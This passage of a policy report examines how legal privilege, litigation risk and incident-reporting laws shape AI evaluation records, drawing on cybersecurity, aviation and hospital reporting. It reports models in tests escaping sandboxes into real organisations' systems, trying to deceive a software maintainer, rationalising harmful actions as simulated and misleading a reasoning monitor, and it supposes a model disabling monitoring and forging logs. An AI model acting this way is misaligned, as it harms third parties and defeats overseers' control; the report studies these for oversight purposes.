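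Another set of messages came from a Slack channel that OpenAI had created at its general counsel's direction for legal questions. The court reviewed each message and found that several weren't privileged. An engineer's offhand remark can therefore be easier to obtain in a lawsuit than a lawyer's memo, even if it was posted in a channel meant for lawyers. Since this was a copyright case, an engineer writing about safety can't easily predict which lawsuit will lead to the message being disclosed.

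Cox and Dabdoub describe a similar result in a criminal case. A defendant had prepared documents with Anthropic's Claude and sent them to his lawyers, and Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that the documents weren't privileged.

The table compares the two companies' records with those of an ordinary test of a model's dangerous abilities.

| Feature | Workday's bias tests | OpenAI's spreadsheet | Ordinary test of dangerous abilities |
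|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' role | Chose the data and directed the work | Asked for the work but left no comments | Usually little or none |
| Purpose | Legal advice | Business, according to the court | Deciding whether and how to release a model |
| Readers | People who needed it for legal advice | No confidentiality label | Engineers, managers and sometimes outside testers |
| Disclosure | Public statement that tests exist | Not the deciding issue | Results in a model card or a report to a regulator |
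| Privileged? | Yes | No | Probably not |

Most evaluation logs would probably fail Beeler's conditions. A developer could meet them by building a separate testing programme around its lawyers, but would then have to be careful about publishing results. Workday's fact sheet was harmless because it mentioned only that the company tested its tools. A lawyer might therefore prefer a model card with the sentence "we test for cyberattack abilities" to one with a score of 18%. California's SB 53 limits this tactic somewhat by requiring large developers to summarise their results.

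A privileged test would also be of little use in the developer's defence. If California's attorney general accused the developer of publishing a misleading score, it would want to use the test to show that it had chosen the measure in good faith, but it would probably have to give up the privilege to do so.

A party that uses tests as evidence may have to reveal the unsuccessful ones too. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a federal court in California held in December 2025 that a party planning to present an AI-driven investigation through its witnesses had to produce the investigators' prompts and outputs, including those from failed attempts. The court compared the successes to a numerator and ruled that the other side was "entitled to discover the denominator".

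By the same reasoning, a developer that told a jury its model had scored 18% might have to produce all 500 runs, including those that crashed, and perhaps any earlier attempts. Lawyers who expect to use a test in court therefore have good reason to insist on the complete log that researchers want.

### Separate tests for lawyers and regulators

Lawyers were recommending separate programmes before the Mobley ruling. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke suggest dividing red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, between two teams. One would test performance and other business concerns, while the other, directed by lawyers, would look for legal risks. Their proposal follows the example of the retailer Target, which ran two investigations of a data breach. A court protected the one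 that Target's lawyers had directed.

They advise companies to use different outside testers for the two programmes, to mention the legal purpose throughout the documents, and to let as few employees as possible read the results. They write that it is safest to disclose nothing from the legal programme to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure minimal, because even a summary could expose the findings behind it.

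Houston Harbaugh draws a similar lesson from Mobley and tells companies to separate tests done to get legal advice from tests done for regulatory compliance. A company that runs a routine compliance test can't expect to make it privileged after someone files a claim. Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross (2026), in *Behind the Privilege Shield*, likewise suggest that a company could lose its privilege if it tested mainly for business reasons, delegated the work to outside consultants or shared the results with a regulator.

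The law firm Ogletree recommends starting every significant AI evaluation, audit and test with a lawyer. But Eichen and colleagues warn that companies may weaken their claims to privilege if they routinely involve lawyers in tests with no real legal purpose.

A test run through lawyers can produce an equally good log, because the lawyers need accurate facts and testers may write more candidly if they expect the record to stay private. Involving lawyers may also encourage testing. In the earlier example of a hidden flaw, a full log added 6 to the developer's expected costs because it had a 0.3 chance of surfacing in court. If privilege cut that chance to 0.05, the log would add only 1, and testing would be much cheaper than not testing.

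But very few people would learn from such a log. Engineers outside the small group who read it might never see a full description of the flaw, and researchers and regulators wouldn't see one at all. A developer could also send its most worrying questions to the lawyers and leave the routine ones for the compliance programme. Its published results would then look better than its complete results, even if every log was honest. The EU's code would make this harder, since companies that sign it must report all relevant evaluation results.

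Legal privilege covers the documents but not the facts in them. An opposing lawyer can still question engineers under oath about what a model did, even if the engineers learned it from a privileged report, but no engineer could recall 500 long transcripts.

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has divided its safety tests this way. Law firms also have an interest in recommending the practice, because it creates work for them.

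### Investigations without a written report

The best evidence of what happens when companies follow this kind of advice comes from cybersecurity. After a data breach, many US companies have a lawyer hire and direct the technical investigators, partly because this may keep the findings out of court. Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 people in the field, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators.

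All 23 lawyers whose answers were analysed said they didn't always encourage investigators to write a final report. About half told investigators not to write one as standard practice. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, because investigators would have to "document all the screw ups" in it.

Several lawyers traced the decline in written reports to 2020, when a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach. One recalled getting written reports about 75% of the time before the ruling and at most 25% of the time afterwards. Another said it was easier to tell opponents "I'm sorry, we don't have one" because they fight hard to get a report.

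Lawyers also edited the reports that investigators did write. One lawyer set the rule "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want a report to describe a server as vulnerable. Some lawyers kept recommendations out of the reports, because a client that received nine and followed only three could look negligent after the next breach.

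Lawyers were more likely to request a written report if the company's security had been good, and less likely if the company had been careless or expected a lawsuit. The worst failures could therefore be the least documented, and anyone who studied only the written reports would overestimate companies' security.

The people interviewed disagreed about how much harm this did. Investigators complained that clients couldn't track whether they had fixed the problems and that technical staff had no document to support requests for money. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, and some dismissed investigators' recommendations as boilerplate or sales pitches. Both could be right in different cases, since a lawyer might make the record more accurate by deleting an exaggerated warning or make it worse by deleting "vulnerable" from a description of a vulnerable server.

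*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of the largest US cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in less than 5% of claims. A regulator told the researchers that officials still asked for reports "half-heartedly" but that companies mostly weren't writing them. The paper draws on the same 69 interviews, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Both papers acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or what caused them. Woods and colleagues add that people have a reason not to blame their own profession. The percentages for before and after the Capital One ruling come from lawyers' memories. An insurer could check them by counting the reports in its claim files from before and after 2020.

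AI evaluations are also more like the audits and simulated attacks that companies use to find weaknesses before a breach than like the investigations that follow one. Courts have mostly refused to treat such audits as privileged. When the health insurer Premera tried to withhold audits from 2013 and 2014, the court called them "normal business functions".

Most of the people interviewed thought the risk of legal exposure discouraging these audits was more theoretical than real, because the benefit of finding a weakness far outweighed the legal danger. Some lawyers worried that legal exposure did deter certain clients, and one warned that a frank assessment could become "a roadmap for plaintiffs".

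The lawyers had more influence on how companies recorded the results. They removed alarming labels, dramatic language and unrealistic deadlines from reports. One lawyer described an assessment with terrible results that the investigators, on the lawyer's instructions, never finalised. This suggests that AI developers would keep testing but write more guarded records.

AI test logs may be harder to sanitise, though, because software such as Inspect records a transcript automatically, and nobody can tone it down without altering the data. Legal caution would more likely affect what people write, such as explanations of odd runs, summaries for managers and messages to colleagues. A researcher could still rescore the test from the transcripts but might not learn which runs had worried the engineers.

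### The allegations against Meta

Meta faces the strongest allegations that legal caution stopped research. In September 2025, six current and former employees alleged that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed studies of children's safety in virtual reality. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports their claim that the legal team wanted to "establish plausible deniability".

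Internal documents indicate that Meta introduced new rules for research on sensitive topics after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked damaging information in 2021. The company advised researchers to "be mindful" of how they framed studies and to avoid words such as "illegal". Lawyers worry about messages like one from 2017, in which a Meta employee estimated that 80% to 90% of users in some virtual rooms were underage and predicted that this would end up in the headlines.

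In a 2025 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, U.S. senators from both parties alleged that the company had blocked studies, used legal privilege to conceal research and required staff to destroy data. According to whistleblowers, researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead to a discussion of dieting or body image. Meta's legal staff reportedly cited "regulatory concerns" and the company's reputation.

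The letter also mentions an effort to avoid "actual knowledge" that children were using the platform. Under US children's privacy law, a company that runs a service for general audiences takes on extra duties when it actually knows that a user is under 13. Studying users' ages can therefore create legal obligations for the company even if nobody sues.

A Meta spokeswoman called the allegations a "predetermined and false narrative" based on cherry-picked examples, and said the company stood by its researchers' work.

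In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised employees to "remove", "block", "button up" or "limit" parts of studies on teenagers' mental health to reduce legal liability. She ordered Meta to hand over the communications under the crime-fraud exception, which removes attorney-client privilege when a client uses a lawyer's help to further a crime or fraud.

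The ruling did not address whether anyone at Meta followed the advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Judges also disagree about whether such advice loses its protection. In January 2026, a federal judge in California found that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about the company's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), Washington's highest local court declined to overturn Williams's ruling because it contained no "clear and indisputable error", which is a much weaker finding than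 that the ruling was correct.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had supported Meta in that court. Its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a 2023 article for company lawyers titled *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Advice to write carefully is evidently routine, and much of it may be harmless.

Meta's case is better evidence of a chilling effect than the advice to AI developers, because staff described particular studies they could not carry out. But nobody has published a count of the studies that Meta approved, changed or rejected before and after 2021. The new rules also followed a leak and an outcry in Congress, so the company may have feared bad publicity as much as lawsuits. And the studies were of people using a product, and a company can avoid that kind of research more easily than the tests it needs to decide whether to release an AI model.

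### The legal risks of not testing

Companies can also face legal trouble for not testing. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises employers to test their AI tools for bias regularly and document the results well. If a tool disadvantages a protected group, the employer can be liable even without intending to discriminate. An employer that lacks the relevant data may fare worse, because a court or agency can infer from the missing data that the tool was biased.

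Frontier AI laws contain no such inference. A developer that skips a test still risks a negligence claim, or a fine in California if it had promised to run the test, but these risks give an engineer little reason to investigate something odd that no framework mentions.

US law punishes the destruction of evidence more clearly. If a company loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the records, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

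These penalties make it very risky to delete a bad log after an accident. But they generally don't apply to a worry that an engineer never wrote down, or to a log that a company deleted on its normal schedule before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. They may therefore lead a cautious company to write less, as the breach lawyers' refusal to commission reports suggests.

Companies have long asked courts for a general privilege for honest self-criticism, arguing that without it they would stop examining their own mistakes. Courts have mostly declined, which gives companies one reason to involve lawyers in tests. Some scholars want legislators to create new protections instead. In 1992, the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect a cruise company's routine safety reviews from an injured worker's lawyers. It reasoned that companies have many other reasons to carry out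 such reviews, above all to avoid lawsuits over unsafe conditions.

The cybersecurity interviews mostly support the court's prediction that companies would keep looking for dangers, but they give less reason to expect that companies would record their findings candidly.

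## What makes organisations report AI incidents candidly?

People report failures more readily to someone who can't punish them, but even then they leave out much of what goes wrong. Aviation and hospitals have decades of experience with this kind of reporting. AI developers have only a few cases, mostly from 2026, in which models under test got into outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic found its cases by searching its logs, one of them about seven months after the event. Reporting therefore depends on whether developers keep and read their logs, as well as whether they are willing to disclose what they find.

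### What developers must report

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model if someone is hurt or killed as a result, and must report a catastrophic risk that comes true and does harm. The only incident it must report when nobody has been harmed is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

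Under California's SB 53, a company need not report a theft of model weights that causes only financial loss, unless it leads to a catastrophe. The law's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that includes thefts that damage property, but this affects only which employees the section protects, not what the company must report.

The EU's Code of Practice covers more. Companies that sign it must report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches. They must report an incident even if it is only reasonably likely that their model was involved. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as signatories. Meta hasn't signed, so it must show in some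 other way that it complies with the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
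| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| First report | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, any link to internal use | Same as California | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model, available evidence of its role, response |
| Later reports | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
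| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other officials | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may pass it to other officials | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | No publication duty |
| Retention of incident records | No period set | No period set | At least five years |

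New York's deadline is much shorter than California's and harder to put off. In California, the reporting period starts when a developer "discovers" an incident. SB 53 doesn't define that word, so a developer might argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation ended. In New York, the period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. But neither period starts if a developer never reads its logs. Large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they identify incidents, and could be fined for not following that description, though they choose how demanding the process is.

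A developer could write a report that meets California's requirements in one paragraph. The final EU report must include a root cause analysis that describes the model's inputs and outputs, the factors that produced those outputs, and any safeguards that failed. A company would struggle to write this analysis without a transcript.

Under the European Commission's code, companies must also track information relevant to incidents in advance, because it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of one. They must look for incidents in outside sources such as police reports, news and social media, and make it easier for users and other companies to report problems.

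Under the EU rules, a near miss alone doesn't require a report. A company has to include data on near misses in a serious incident report, however, if they form part of a pattern that is probably connected to the incident. It may also have to reassess its safety framework if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable.

### Confidential reports in court

Developers and members of the public can both report incidents through California's portal, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page says they can do so "confidentially". This is true in the limited sense that SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, which normally lets anyone request a Californian agency's documents. A journalist who asks for a report can therefore expect a refusal.

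A plaintiff can request the developer's copy of an incident report through discovery, without using the Public Records Act. SB 53 doesn't make that copy privileged. The state might be able to resist a subpoena for its own copy, but that wouldn't protect the developer's copy, the log behind it or the engineers' messages about it. Ordinary legal privilege is also unlikely to cover a report written for a regulator, and the judge in the Workday case ordered the company to hand over its regulatory filings.

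New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same gap. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and doesn't let private citizens sue for violations, but someone hurt by a model could still sue for negligence and use the report as evidence. Under the EU's code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which may reassure companies in Europe but doesn't bind American courts.

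A developer's lawyer therefore has good reason to edit the report before it goes to the state. The law requires only a "short and plain statement", so the lawyer can legally leave out a lot. The EU's longer list makes a sanitised report easier to spot, but it also gives a plaintiff more to ask for.

### When does a test result become an incident?

Developers try to provoke bad behaviour in tests. If they had to report every time a model lied in such a test, they would have a reason to run fewer or gentler tests. California and New York avoid this by excluding deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" from their reporting requirements.

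The exclusion doesn't cover every event during a test. Suppose a developer gives a model an ordinary programming test, and the model disables the monitoring software and forges its activity record. The test wasn't designed to elicit deception, so the event could be reportable if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer would be the first to judge whether the event was reportable, and it could describe the test's purpose broadly.

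The table applies the rules to some invented events.

| Event | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A model deceives its developer in a test of deception | Not reportable | Ordinary test result |
| A model hides its actions from its developer in a programming test | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Not reportable unless it leads to serious harm |
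| A model under test breaks into a real company's systems, but nobody is hurt | Not reportable unless it also deceived its developer or caused a catastrophe | Probably reportable within five days if the breach is serious |
| A model under test tries to break in and fails | Same as above | Near miss |
| A developer loses control of a model, which seriously injures one person | Reportable | Reportable within 15 days |

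The third row is close to what happened in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. By the end of September, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) listed incidents involving OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

Anthropic has described four incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models got into real organisations' systems while trying to complete their tasks. In one case, harmful software ran on 15 outside systems.

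The *Incident Report* from the British AI Security Institute (AISI) describes models that took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see the most the models could do. The worst case was an attempt to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

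None of the four Anthropic incidents appears to meet California's definition. Anthropic reported no injuries or catastrophic losses, and it found that the models never tried to conceal evidence of their actions. In AISI's tests, a model deceived outsiders. The law refers to deception "against the frontier developer", so it might not apply even if a model had deceived AISI's own staff. AISI isn't a developer, so it has no duty to report under these laws.

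California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the OpenAI incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". A company may have several motives for such a request, including better public relations after an embarrassing incident. Even so, both Wiener and one of the main companies the law regulates found it too narrow.

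The EU's code probably reaches further. It covers the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches to report within five days. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24, told the affected organisations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. It didn't say in its public account whether it had told the AI Office. It could have argued that some of the breaches weren't serious enough to report.

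A harm threshold keeps the number of reports manageable for regulators, who can't investigate every odd event in a test. But it also makes whether an incident must be reported depend on luck. In one Anthropic test, a network setting made the difference between a simulated attack and an actual one. Anthropic later rebuilt the incident as a simulation, in which Claude Mythos 5, the model with the most worrying behaviour, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. In law these are only test results, because nothing in the simulation was real.

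Models in these tests often reason that their targets are simulated, which can make bad behaviour look harmless. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for this belief. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. AISI (2026) likewise calls its own case "a serious incident" although it caused no real-world harm.

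### How the testers found out

Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The review started on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

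But the review missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent that Anthropic used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs in which models also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August, while gathering transcripts for a planned outside investigation by METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents involved only seven runs, so a random sample would probably have missed them.

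Anthropic could do this search because it still had the transcripts. A company that routinely deleted transcripts after 90 days, as California's law allows, would have lost those from the January run before the search began, and possibly those from the April runs too.

AISI noticed its incident sooner, within three days of the first unsanctioned action. On July 28, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour. They then used software and expert readers to review all 122 runs of the test, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI went on to scan about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

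The alarm was a general one for AISI's computers, and nobody was watching the test itself as it ran. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring" and that this lack of monitoring was what the otherwise different incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had in common.

The logs also let Anthropic correct its first explanation. In July, it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after reading the transcripts more thoroughly and rerunning parts of them with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based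 only on what the models had written.

That revision is a reason to favour staged reports like the EU's. A company that must report within days will get some things wrong and needs a way to correct them without looking dishonest. In California and New York, amending a report is optional, so the first explanation could remain the official one.

A transcript can mislead its readers too. Anthropic tested new software that monitors models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's arguments led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Investigators therefore need a record of the model's actions as well as its stated reasons.

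Both organisations published within about a week of finding their incidents, and the victims Anthropic contacted would probably not have found out otherwise. This is some evidence that legal risk doesn't always stop developers from disclosing incidents. OpenAI's disclosure may have made it riskier for other companies to keep quiet, since customers and regulators would now ask whether they had checked. But this evidence leaves out any company that found an incident and didn't disclose it. Subpoenas followed in the autumn, so the next company to find something similar will know more about the legal risks of disclosure.

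### Proposals for AI incident reporting

Most proposals combine compulsory reports of serious harm with some voluntary channel for the rest. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and reports from ordinary citizens. A combined system can capture incidents outside the legal definition without depending entirely on goodwill. Their 2025 follow-up sets out standard details for compulsory reports so that analysts can compare incidents.

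*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, 2025) studies nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries. It separates several choices that people often conflate, including whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter is anonymous, whether near misses count, and whether the recipient is a regulator. A country could, for instance, require people to tell a regulator about actual harm and let them report near misses to an agency with no power to punish.

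Public databases are the cheapest option. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have built up since 2020, relies largely on news stories and other public sources. It can show which harms recur, and no company can veto an entry. But it can't include events that no outsider has noticed, such as Anthropic's incidents before the company published them.

Public sources rarely contain enough information to explain why an AI agent did something. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into the system (such as its training data), its circumstances (such as malicious instructions on a web page), and the agent's own errors (such as misunderstanding a request). To tell these apart, investigators may need the activity log, documentation of the system, and information about the agent's tools. The paper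 therefore recommends rules on what companies should keep and make available to investigators, and on what incident reports should contain.

If Anthropic's later account is right, its incidents had causes of all three types. The network was misconfigured, the models misread their surroundings, and something in their training probably made them prone to this mistake, although the company couldn't identify a single root cause. In a California-style report, the company could have described the first cause and left out the other two.

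### What pilots get for reporting

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a hill near Washington, DC, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about their approach and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which knows a lot about aircraft and has no power to discipline pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. Analysts remove identifying details, warn the FAA and airlines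 about urgent hazards, and publish many of the reports in a searchable database.

Pilots also have an incentive to report, because the FAA won't impose a fine or suspension on a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days. The protection doesn't apply to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or to anyone whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. It can't use the NASA report against the pilot, but it can use evidence from elsewhere, such as radar data.

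The number of reports suggests that this bargain gets people to report, but it doesn't show what share of their mistakes they report. NASA warns that its figures can't measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and navigation also improved, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

A similar scheme for AI should grant immunity only to developers that keep their full test logs. Radar data exist whether or not a pilot reports an incident, but an AI developer controls almost all the evidence of what its model did in a test. Without this condition, a company could file an uninformative report, receive protection and delete the evidence.

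Anonymity would also be harder to provide than in aviation. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, so a description of an incident might identify the company. A scheme could protect the engineer who reports more easily than it could protect the employer. SB 53's whistleblower rules offer no special channel for an engineer who wants to report an honest mistake that broke no law.

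Immunity and audits can each encourage developers to report incidents. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a developer finds a near miss that has a 10% chance of coming out even if it isn't reported. The developer would lose $40 million if that happened, so silence costs an expected $4 million. If reporting costs $6 million in legal fees and bad publicity, a developer that cares only about money stays silent. Limited immunity that cut the cost of reporting to $3 million would change its decision. So would audits that raised the chance of discovery to 20%, because silence would then cost an expected $8 million. Immunity is probably easier to introduce, but audits would also catch incidents the developer had missed.

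### How much do hospital staff report?

US hospitals have stronger legal protection than pilots. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports and analyses of errors to an approved patient safety organisation, which studies them and gives advice. The law makes this material privileged, so a patient's lawyer usually can't obtain it. The privilege doesn't cover medical records or documents the hospital keeps for other purposes. The patient can learn from the records what treatment the staff gave, but may never see the hospital's own view of what went wrong.

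Some AI developers might want a similar arrangement, which would let them analyse failures privately while the underlying log remains available as evidence. The hospitals' experience suggests it would help developers less than they might hope. In 2019, the inspector general of the US health department reported that 59% of general hospitals in the Medicare programme worked with a patient safety organisation, and that most of those found it useful. But a hospital's participation doesn't show how much harm its staff report.

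Researchers can check whether harm gets reported by searching patients' records for harm and then looking for a matching report. David Classen and colleagues (2011) did this for 795 patients at three US hospitals. Of the 393 harmful events they identified, a systematic review of the records found 354, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems recorded four.

National figures are better but still low. The inspector general estimated in 2012 that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured 14% of harmful events among Medicare patients in October 2008. The rules implementing the 2005 law had not yet taken effect that month, so the estimate can't show that the privilege failed. A 2025 report on patients in October 2018 found that hospitals had captured about half of the harm, but it included harm detected by means other than staff reports, so reporting may have improved less than the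 two figures suggest. The share of patients harmed barely changed, from 27% to 25%.

The gap seems to arise mainly because staff don't recognise events as reportable, rather than because they fear lawsuits. In the 2012 study, hospital managers said that staff hadn't thought of about 62% of all the harmful events as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't reported this time. A privilege wouldn't lead a nurse to report a bad drug reaction that seemed like a normal complication. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company might not report a model's escape from a test network that seemed like an ordinary configuration problem. A definition that covers only events that cause injury might encourage that attitude.

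The gap also makes counts of reports unreliable. Suppose AI developers have 50 incidents one year and report seven of them, or 14%. The next year they have 40 and report 20, or half. Anyone reading California's annual summary would think that incidents had almost tripled, when they had fallen by a fifth. If officials praised companies for reporting few incidents, they would be rewarding the ones that looked least carefully.

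The hospital studies and Anthropic's experience both suggest that searching records works better than waiting for reports. Searching is easier for AI developers than for hospitals, because software can scan millions of transcripts, while a trained person has to review a patient's chart. But a scan can also fail, as the search that missed the January incident did.

### What confidentiality hides

Confidential reporting can hide a dangerous pattern from the people who most need to know about it. For years, the FDA let makers of some medical devices file summary reports of malfunctions outside its public database. In 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had filed at least 1.1 million such reports since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden database contained nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.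 Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers far more reliable than they were. The agency ended the programme and released the old data after the story.

The device makers had followed the rules, and the regulator had the reports. Candid reports therefore aren't enough if the agency receiving them lacks the staff or the will to act. California and New York will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents, and must leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or weaken a developer's security. So a customer choosing between two models may not learn which one was involved in an incident.

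Victims also complain that confidentiality can deprive them of evidence for a claim. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to hospitals' records of harmful incidents. A hospital later cited the federal patient safety law to withhold such records from the family of a woman with a brain injury, but the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family in 2017. Hospitals argued that rulings like this would discourage staff from reporting. The inspector general's findings suggest that the effect might be modest, since staff often fail to report for other reasons.

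The AI incident rules in California, New York and the EU's code require developers to inform officials but not the organisation whose systems a model has entered, so victims might not learn of the intrusion. Anthropic told the affected organisations voluntarily. A duty to notify victims would add little paperwork for developers, and it would matter most in cases like Anthropic's, where the victims hadn't noticed the intrusion.

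## Can one set of records serve both scientists and regulators?

Scientists and regulators can probably share one set of raw records, such as transcripts, settings and scores, but no single rule would keep those records useful to both. A good design has to meet three requirements. Other teams must be able to repeat the work. The record must be complete, including failed and unwelcome runs. And people must be willing to write candidly in it, even though a regulator or an opposing lawyer may read it later. Most of the proposals meet only one or two of these requirements.

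### Plans written before the test

Preregistration means filing the plan for a test before seeing any results, as medical researchers do in trial registries. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a six-phase procedure for AI tests. The table applies the procedure to the invented cyberattack test, in which the developer had promised extra safeguards if its model scored 20% or more.

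| Phase | What the team does | In the cyberattack test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose, the target of the test, the resources and the risks | Decide whether the model needs extra safeguards |
| 2. Evaluation design | Chooses and justifies the methods and the analysis | Five attempts at each of 100 tasks; count the tasks solved at least once |
| 3. Project plan | Sets a timetable, then files the whole plan in a time-stamped repository | File the plan on March 1 |
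| 4. Data collection | Pilots the setup, runs the full test and cleans the data | 500 runs, of which 30 crash |
| 5. Data analysis | Explores the data, does the planned analysis and checks how robust it is | 34 of the 100 tasks solved |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draws conclusions and files a final report that explains any departure from the plan | Report 34% and explain what happened to the crashed runs |

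The team can depart from the plan. In phase 5, testers may adjust their analysis after a first look at the data. The developer could still switch from the 34% measure to the 18% one, but it would have to explain the switch in its final report, and anyone with the original plan could check the report against it.

Carro and colleagues respond to two common objections to preregistration: that it takes too much work up front and that it prevents exploration. They argue that early planning avoids expensive mistakes later, and that testers can explore as much as they like if they say which analyses they hadn't planned.

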